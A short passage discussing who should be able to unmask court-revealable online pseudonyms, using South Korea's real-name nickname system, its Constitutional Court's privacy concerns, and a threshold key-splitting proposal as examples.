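A different problem with pseudonyms that a court can open is deciding who may open them. South Korea's nicknames were a crude version, since readers could not see the name but the authorities could obtain it. The improvement on the nickname forum suggests that a hidden name can restrain people. But the Constitutional Court worried that investigators would use identity data for purposes other than those sites had collected it for. Dividing the key among five organisations and requiring three to cooperate would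 make secret misuse harder, but it would add little protection if all five answered to the same government. A victim abroad might also struggle to get an order that any of them would obey.
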